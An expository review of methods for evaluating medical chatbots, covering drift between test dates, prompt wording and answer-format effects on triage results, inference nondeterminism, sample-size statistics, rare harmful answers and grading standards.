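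Testing a chatbot on three dates is better than testing it on two, because a short gap between two of the tests gives some idea of the ordinary variation. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 about bowel disease on days 0, 15 and 180 of a study that ran from April to November 2024. It got 47, 47 and 50 of 51 true-or-false questions right, and 46, 47 and 43 of 51 multiple-choice questions. Within the first 15 days, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, even though the totals barely moved.

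Ozturk and colleagues describe the later fall in multiple-choice accuracy as drift. Between day 15 and day 180, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions rose over the same period, so the study gives little reason to think that ChatGPT got better or worse overall.

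Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) reported the most tightly controlled comparison in *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*. They showed three chatbots 300 X-rays, half of them with a fracture, in mid-December 2025 and again in mid-January 2026, using the same prompt both times. The named versions (ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) also stayed the same, since their successors came out only in February. ChatGPT's accuracy went from 83.0% to 77.8%, Gemini's from 77.7% to 73.6% and Claude's from 46.3% to 54.9%. The team found none of these shifts statistically significant.

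That finding depends on counts that don't match the accuracy figures. For ChatGPT, the team counted eight images that went from right to wrong and four that went from wrong to right. A net loss of four images in 300 would lower accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but the reported fall is 5.2 points. The mismatch is greater for Claude. If the chatbots read all 300 images again, then based on its January scores, Claude found only about 60 of the 150 fractures, down from 122 in December. At least 62 correct readings would then have become wrong, but the team counted 13. None of the January accuracy figures is a possible percentage of 300 images, so some images may be missing from the second round. Until someone reconciles the numbers, the study can't establish either stability or change.

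Aydogan and colleagues rightly note that they can rule out a new named version but can't tell a silent change from random variation. A doctor using the same website couldn't either. GPT-5.2 had been public for only three days when they first tested it, so OpenAI may still have been adjusting it.

The clearest evidence of stable performance comes from models that had openly changed. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared older and newer models on 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing exam. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% in March 2025, and its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 91.0% in February 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o scored 87.2%, and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 89.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers turned web search off and told the newer models not to look up answers, which removes one of the problems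 with the UK study.

A steady score therefore doesn't prove that the system has stayed the same. Two different models can each get about 550 of 600 questions right while missing different ones. Wang and colleagues compared scores for the whole exam, for its four units, and for easier and harder questions, but they didn't compare answers to individual questions. When the older model already scores 92% on an exam, a better model also has little room to score higher.

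None of these five studies can establish that a provider silently changed a model. To get closer, a team could ask every question ten times on each date and have graders mark both batches together without knowing the dates. The spread within a date would show how much the answers vary anyway, so only a larger difference between dates would point to a change. Even then, the team would learn only that something in the product had changed, not whether it was the model, the instructions or the search.

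### How long a snapshot lasts

Dated snapshots solve part of this problem, but only while the provider keeps them running. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, in 2023 OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, less time than many papers take to get from testing to publication. Dima and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, four of which were no longer available by January 2024. Their paper is dated April 2025, so by the time it appeared, nobody could repeat the work on those four.

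Some snapshots have since lasted much longer. OpenAI's 6 August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was still available in December 2025, 16 months later, and log-probability tracking had detected no change in it since June. A study that used it in late 2024 could have been repeated a year later on what appears to be the same model. It makes sense to check a snapshot's planned retirement date before testing and to choose one with plenty of time left.

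Retiring a model also limits how it can be compared with newer ones. While both models are available, a team can put the same questions to them in the same week and have the same people grade the answers. After the old model is retired, the team has to compare new answers with old records, as Wang and colleagues did with scores from eleven months earlier. This works reasonably well for multiple-choice exams, where the answer key is fixed, but much less well for the clinic's 1-to-5 ratings, because the doctors may have become stricter or more lenient in the meantime.

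A snapshot also keeps only the model constant. The UK and X-ray teams both used ordinary chat websites, where they couldn't select a dated snapshot or preserve the hidden instructions and search results used with the model.

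## How the choice and wording of questions change the result

Even if the clinic tests a snapshot that never changes, its staff still choose the questions, the wording and the language. They can add instructions about how to answer, and they can stop after one message or carry on a conversation. Any of these choices can change the score.

### Where the questions come from

Researchers often gather more questions than they need and then cut the list. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, collected 92 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children from search trends, parents' forums, patient leaflets, guidelines and expert discussions. They kept 44, only one of which was about emergency care. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* cut 118 questions about diabetic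 nerve pain to 60. It dropped some requests for individual doses and some descriptions of immediate emergencies because they couldn't be turned into standard questions or because a broader question already covered them. Neither study asked patients or parents to help choose the final list.

General questions are easier to grade and reuse, but a chatbot that correctly explains when a foot ulcer is urgent may still fail to recognise an urgent one in a patient's rambling description.

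### Changing only the wording

A model is prompt-sensitive if its results depend heavily on how someone words or lays out the same request. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several early tests that found large effects. Sclar and colleagues found that scores changed when they altered only the capitalization, spacing and separators in a prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that a paraphrase could change which model scored higher. Cao and colleagues measured a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

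Newer models seem less sensitive to prompt wording on average. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. On school science questions, almost all the chat models were also less sensitive than the base models they came from.

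Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested a change in wording that patients could easily make, from a positive question to a negative one. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions using the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then recorded whether, according to each answer, the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or left it the same, or the evidence was uncertain.

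The answers to the two framings of a question agreed 72.0% of the time. When the models answered the positive question twice, those two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore arose without any change in wording, and the framing added about four percentage points. Without the repeated question, a team would have attributed all of the disagreement to framing.

The effect was larger in conversations where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. Yun and colleagues had expected framing to matter more in plain language than in technical language, but they found no such difference. They suggest that the trial summaries may have reduced any difference, since every model was given the same evidence.

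Rewording a question can also change its meaning by accident. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, had a model reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, for example by spelling out abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They told the model not to change the clinical facts, but 239 of the 2,000 rewordings failed checks by language models and a clinician. Experiments on wording need checks like these, because a model that changes its answer when the question's meaning has changed hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

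The team then tested 16 small open models on the remaining 1,761 rewordings. It read each model's choice directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, which removes random variation between runs. Extra medical training did not consistently make the models more stable.

### Added instructions and the ChatGPT Health dispute

Many teams add instructions to the question. Shi and colleagues told every chatbot to use plain language for parents and to state clearly when a child needed medical evaluation or urgent care. One of the reasons their graders could mark an answer unsafe was that it left out urgent-care advice in an emergency. A worried parent is unlikely to remind the chatbot to give that advice.

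The nerve pain team added no instructions, and its graders marked 28 of 300 answers unsafe, almost the same share as in the vitamin D study (20 of 220). These figures don't show that the chatbots were equally safe on both topics, because the reminder may have prevented some omissions about vitamin D. Shi and colleagues didn't test the questions without it.

Instructions about the form of the answer can have a larger effect, and they are at the centre of a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how urgently it told patients to seek care. They wrote 60 patient descriptions (vignettes) and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Every message asked for an explanation, a confidence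 rating and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The template also told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), choosing C instead of D. All 64 responses came from four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each condition had one vignette with test results and one without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would have given an under-triage rate of 17%.

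Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the template had contributed to the failures. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested six other models through APIs, using one version of each of the 60 vignettes. They used the original wording and a patient-style rewrite, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter.

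| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Acceptable triage level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full template | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. In patient-style free text, every error on the emergencies was a C. When the vignette described ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The grading models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they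 often recorded C. When the same message required a single-letter answer, all 12 answers were D.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the advice may have changed as well as the scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format. The six free-text answers to the original wording of that vignette give more direct evidence about scoring. One grading model counted only one of the six as sending the patient to the emergency department, while the other counted five.

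Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma scenario. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25, and for two Claude models it was 25 in both formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), by a team with some of the same members, found that multiple choice helped some smaller open models and hurt another. Newer models may be less sensitive to the answer format on average, but it can still reverse the result for a particular case.

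Adding a role to the prompt can also change scores. In a preliminary test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style messages. Without it, the model had scored 74.2% when answering in free text and 86.7% when required to answer with a letter. The team ran this test only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

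Ramaswamy and colleagues used their template because it let them code 960 answers unambiguously, but they acknowledge that it couldn't capture the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. They also argue that ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with real patients, who would describe their symptoms less clearly.

The re-test gives good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which AI chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health recognizes them reliably. None of the six models tested was GPT-5 mini, the model ChatGPT Health used at the time. In every format, the models chose the emergency department at most a third of the time for the asthma vignette without test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians classed this case as a clear emergency, but the clinician who checked the re-test did not think that the patient, who could still speak in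 full sentences, necessarily needed the emergency department.

Other triage tests have found very different rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). The cases and the model differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rate doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

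### Follow-up questions and other languages

Most of these tests end after the model's first reply, so the patient can't respond. In the re-test, about 60% of the patient-style free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. The graders had to treat these first replies as final advice.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) requires every message to contain all the facts needed to choose the right level of urgency. That makes the grading fairer, but it also gives the chatbot information that a doctor would often have to ask for.

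Teams also choose the language of their questions. The vitamin D and nerve pain teams worked in eastern China but asked their questions in English, even when they tested Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* used Chinese questions about sight loss. *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* warns that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had a limited ability to interpret Chinese medical terms. To measure the effect of language, a team would have to ask the same chatbots the same questions repeatedly in both languages and check that the translations matched.

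### When members of the public do the typing

In all of these studies, researchers decided what to type. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let members of the public decide in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

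The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, and each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

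These percentages measure different things. The test of the model alone shows what it can do with a complete and tidy description. In the other test, a participant succeeded only if they mentioned the important symptoms, the model suggested a relevant condition, and they picked it out from the other suggestions.

Bean and colleagues found that information was lost at several stages. Of the 30 conversations they read, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of all conversations, depending on the model. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants often didn't include the right one in their final answer. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency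 care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have had more chances to be right.

Tests without human participants didn't predict how well people would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about topics where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

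The study is limited because it used models available in 2024 and its participants were reading about symptoms, not feeling them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but finding out whether that helps would take another study with real users. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

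### One standard prompt or many

If two chatbots receive the same standard prompt, a difference in wording can't explain why one scores higher. A second team can also reuse the prompt, which makes the study easier to repeat.

However, the ranking of systems under one prompt may not hold under another. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' re-test, no model came first in more than one of the four formats:

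- Claude Opus 4.6 led with the original template (85.8%).
- Gemini 3.1 Pro led with the original wording and free-text answers (86.7%).
- GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first with patient-style messages and free-text answers (81.7%).
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with patient-style messages and a single letter (87.5%).

With only 60 vignettes, chance probably explains some of this reshuffling. Still, a hospital's choice of model could have depended on which set of results it saw.

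Varied prompts are closer to real use, since patients don't write to a template, and they show whether a chatbot still scores well when questions are reworded. But they can make studies harder to compare. If a clinic collects ten wordings from its patients while a hospital uses a model to generate ten, a difference between their scores may come from the wordings.

A compromise is to publish a set of prompts before testing and draw from it at random. Suppose the clinic and the hospital agree on 30 questions and ten wordings of each, and a doctor checks that the wordings mean the same thing. A chatbot's score is then its average over all 300 prompts:

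score = (1/300) × Σxᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to wording j of question i passes and 0 if it fails. Neither team has to use all 300 prompts. If the clinic draws one wording at random for each question, its 30 answers give an unbiased estimate of the score. The hospital can estimate the same score from its own random draw if it tests the same system and grades the answers the same way. To compare two chatbots, a team would give both the same set of drawn prompts.

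Reporting the set of prompts a team could have used gives readers more information than printing only the prompts it did use, as 93 of the 137 early papers did. The prompts in the set can differ in more than wording. For example, half could ask for a single-letter answer and half for free text, as long as teams report the results for the two halves separately.

Drawing one wording per question reduces grading but doesn't show how much each result depends on wording. To measure that, a team has to try several wordings of the same question. Alkaeed and colleagues propose two useful measures: the share of rewordings that change the model's answer, and whether any rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. If a chatbot passes the original question about a sore throat and eight of nine rewordings, its average is still 90%, but the second measure flags the question as unstable.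 Testing every wording takes more grading. With all 300 prompts, the clinic's two doctors would have to give 600 scores per chatbot instead of 60.

A declared set is only as realistic as its prompts. A careful rewording keeps every clinical fact, whereas many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out important ones. Teams could add incomplete messages, perhaps taken from real conversations, but the best first reply to such a message is often a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so a model can ask for missing information before anyone scores its advice. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field but haven't yet run it.

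## Random variation between answers and the number of questions

The clinic's 80% depends partly on which answers the chatbot happened to give and which 30 questions the staff happened to write. Basic statistics can show how much each source of chance matters, and whether the doctors should grade repeated answers to the same questions or answers to new ones.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

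Most of the variation is deliberate. Before producing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. Chauvin and colleagues give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and picks the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would pick that token 55% of the time at a temperature of 2, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the most likely token. One different token can change the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

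A temperature of zero ought to give identical answers every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers handle several people's requests together:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
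2. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, that slight difference can change which one comes first.

Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased processing time from 26 seconds to 42.

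LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running models. A team can use it with an open-weight model on its own computers, but a team using a company's API depends on the company to offer something like it. Some APIs let users set a "seed", a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but *A review for navigating the trade-offs* reports that studies found outputs still differed.

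Rounding can change a model's scores as well as the wording of its answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the batch size and the number and type of processors changed.

Lowering the temperature just to get identical answers would be unwise, even if it worked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that it changes the behaviour under test. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one in three to certainty. At a temperature of 1, its average score is 67%. At zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it scores 75% on every run. That score is repeatable, but it describes a setting that patients may never encounter.

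*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measured the effect of temperature on a small medical model, using 1,273 exam questions. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the average score fell only from 71.7% to 69.1%, but the share of questions that the model answered with almost perfect consistency fell from 88% to 61%.

### More runs or more questions

Miller splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average is:

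variance = B/n + W/(nk)

B is the between-question variance, which reflects how much the chatbot's chance of passing differs from one question to another. W is the within-question variance, which reflects how much the result changes between runs of the same question. The standard error is the square root of the total. Suppose B is 0.10 and W is 0.06, which is consistent with a pass rate of 80%:

| Questions (n) | Runs of each (k) | Answers to grade | Standard error |
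|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.073 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.061 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.023 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the clinic's 80% has a margin of about 14 percentage points. Running every question five times would narrow the margin only to 12 points, and no number of runs could get it below 11, because repeats don't reduce B/n. If the doctors are willing to grade 150 answers, using 150 different questions would give a margin of about 6 points.

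Repeats are much more useful if the clinic cares only about its 30 questions, perhaps because it prints them in a leaflet. The questions are then no longer a sample from a larger set, so B drops out of the formula. Five runs would cut the standard error from 0.045 to 0.020. Repeats are useful for the same reason to a team that wants to know whether a chatbot has changed its answers to a fixed set of questions.

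A team that repeats its questions should not count every answer as separate evidence. If the clinic treated 150 answers to 30 questions as 150 independent results, it would report a standard error of 0.033 when the correct figure is 0.061. Related questions cause a similar problem. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

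In medicine, the 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from only four vignettes. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* ran every case ten times because different users may get different advice for the same input. But only two of its cases were emergencies, so the repeated runs provide a good deal of evidence about those two cases and very little about emergencies in general.

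The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, but the clinic's staff wrote down whatever came to mind. If they forgot about emergencies, adding more runs or more questions chosen the same way would not correct the score.

### Comparing two chatbots

Suppose the clinic's chatbot passes 24 of 30 questions (80%), and another team's chatbot passes 21 of 30 different questions (70%). Assume that both teams drew their questions from the same pool and graded them identically. The standard error of the difference combines those of the two scores:

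√(0.80 × 0.20/30 + 0.70 × 0.30/30) = 0.111

The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +32, so the clinic's chatbot could be much better than the other or somewhat worse. Each team would need about 290 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

If both chatbots answer the same questions, researchers can use a paired comparison, which matches the results question by question and makes the estimate of the difference more precise. Suppose both chatbots pass 20 of the 30 questions, only the first passes another four, only the second passes one, and both fail five. The totals are still 24 and 21, but the interval narrows to roughly −4 to +24 percentage points. That still includes zero, and McNemar's test on the five questions where the chatbots differ gives a p-value of 0.375. With 300 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be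 about +6 to +14 points.

Repeats also achieve more in a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the between-question variance, so random variation between runs makes up more of what remains. Suppose both chatbots have the B and W used above and mostly struggle with the same questions (a correlation of 0.8). With 30 questions, the standard errors of the difference would be:

| Design | One run each | Five runs each |
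|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Same questions | 0.073 | 0.046 |

Only the last design could distinguish a 10-point gap from zero, and then only barely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in real tests of coding and mathematics. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance when the analysis used one run and ignored pairing. Pairing alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang tested only tasks with right or wrong answers, so the gain for health advice may differ.

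The study of diabetic nerve pain, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, used a paired design with one run per question. ChatGPT and Gemini had the same median score for following guidelines, but when compared question by question, ChatGPT scored an average of 2.78 points out of 100 higher, with an interval of 1.25 to 4.31. Pairing helped less with safety because unsafe answers were rare. Each chatbot gave between 3 and 9 unsafe answers out of 60 (5% to 15%). The test found no significant difference between the chatbots, but the researchers rightly declined to conclude that they were equally safe.

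### How often a second run changes the verdict

Several teams have asked recent chatbots the same medical questions twice and checked whether the results agreed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered breathing problems, *Large language models for late-life depression* covered depression in older people, and *Performance of the Large Language Models* used China's nursing licence exam. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* repeated 16 questions about a male sexual health condition after four days.

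| Topic | Pairs of runs per system | What counted as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | 150 | Clinically consistent advice | ChatGPT-5.5 94.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 89.3%, Grok 4.1 84.7% |
| Late-life depression | 30 | Same verdict on whether the answer was acceptable | ChatGPT 90.0%, Gemini 83.3%, Doubao 73.3% |
| Nursing exam | 237 | Same multiple-choice answer | DeepSeek V3 86.9%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 85.2%, GPT-4o 70.0% |
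| Hard flaccid syndrome | 16 | Same accuracy rating | ChatGPT 87.5% |

Some of the disagreements would matter to a patient. In the study of breathing problems, the two answers contradicted each other in one pair for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. The recommended urgency changed substantially in two pairs for ChatGPT, five for Gemini and eight for Grok.

For pass-or-fail grades, the within-question variance, W, is half the rate at which two runs of the same question disagree, so a W of 0.06 means that 12% of pairs get different grades. The depression study's figures imply a W of about 0.05 for ChatGPT, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.13 for Doubao, although 30 pairs can give only rough estimates. A team can estimate W by running each question only twice, and publishing the estimate would help others decide whether repeats are worth the effort.

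Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare, as the table's third column suggests, and other studies use different measures. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* rated consistency from 1 to 3, giving ChatGPT 2.56 and Copilot 1.89. In their review of tumour board studies, Konzmann and colleagues cite a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, and a study of head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency was 100%. They suggest that stability varies between models, but the difference in cases may explain part of the gap.

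How much answers vary seems to depend on the type of question. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found less variation on real cases of rare disease than on medical licensing questions.

A chatbot's total score can stay stable while its individual answers change, as happened in the bowel disease study. *Performance of large language models* put 335 questions about radiation and cancer biology to three older models five times. GPT-3.5's totals stayed between 201 and 208, yet between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. That narrow range shows only how much the total varies when the same questions are repeated. For a fresh set of questions, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, so it would be a mistake to use the range as the margin of error. Wang makes the same point about similar practices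 elsewhere.

A model's total score can vary between rounds with identical settings. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one measure in three such rounds.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice to 166 of the nursing questions, and 24 of those answers were wrong.

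### Average accuracy and rare harmful answers

An average can also conceal an answer that is usually safe and occasionally dangerous. If each run has a probability ε of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent runs is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% risk of a harmful answer on each run becomes a risk of about 15% of at least one harmful answer over 16 runs. A patient who asks once still faces a 1% risk. But a developer whose chatbot answers the question a million times should expect about 10,000 harmful answers.

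In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 prompts to five chatbots, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times each through the API. They counted how often the chatbot answered directly instead of refusing or deflecting. In about three-quarters of the 300 combinations of prompt, chatbot and access route, the chatbot either answered directly all 100 times or never did. In some others, it answered directly about half the time. On one of the highest-risk prompts, Gemini's website answered directly in 3 of 100 runs, a risk that a small number of runs would usually miss.

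If a chatbot fails on a prompt 3% of the time, five runs have only a 14% chance of catching a failure, and a team would need 99 runs for a 95% chance. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times. That would fairly reliably reveal an even split between two answers, but not a rare failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Even 50 runs, however, would miss a failure that occurs 3% of the time in about a fifth of tests.

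Cantor and colleagues' counts don't directly measure harm. Some prompts asked for help with suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer to those could be what the person needed.

Some researchers score the worst answer instead of the average. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases and estimated the lowest score to expect among k of them. By k = 10, MedGPT's score had fallen by about a third, and Gemini 2.5's and Qwen3's by two-thirds. (Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT.) The worst of ten answers can't score higher than the worst of three, so these scores are comparable only at the same k. They are also sensitive to grading errors, since one unfairly low mark can become the worst score.

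The choice between average and worst case can change which model looks safer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found this with 313 deliberately harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them in a single run without random sampling, but it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 runs with random sampling. The requests came from a test of misuse, so these percentages are weak evidence about answers to patients' questions.

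For health advice, it would help if teams reported the number of harmful answers and the number of runs for each question, so that readers could calculate either kind of figure. The number of questions also matters, because if the clinic's doctors find no harmful answers to their 30 questions, the true rate across similar questions could still be almost 10%.

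## How answers are graded and why the grades do not transfer

All of these calculations take the doctors' verdicts as given, but each verdict also depends on how the team grades. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot about a bad sore throat, and it recommends rest, painkillers and a visit to a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. That answer becomes part of a percentage in five steps:

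1. The team chooses a reference standard, such as a guideline or the graders' own judgement.
2. It chooses a scale, here 1 to 5.
3. A grader gives the answer a 4, because it doesn't mention that trouble breathing is an emergency.
4. The team applies a cut-off. At this clinic a 4 is a pass.
5. The team counts the passes and reports 24 out of 30.

A hospital with a stricter grader or a higher cut-off would fail the same answer, so its percentage would differ from the clinic's even if both had tested the same snapshot on the same questions.

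### What counts as the right answer

An exam key is the easiest reference standard to share, because anyone can check whether a chatbot chose option B. But the people who write keys make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that several physics answers first marked wrong were right, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had exposed the errors in the human solutions. Medical keys can also go out of date when treatment changes, and any key works only for questions with short, fixed answers.

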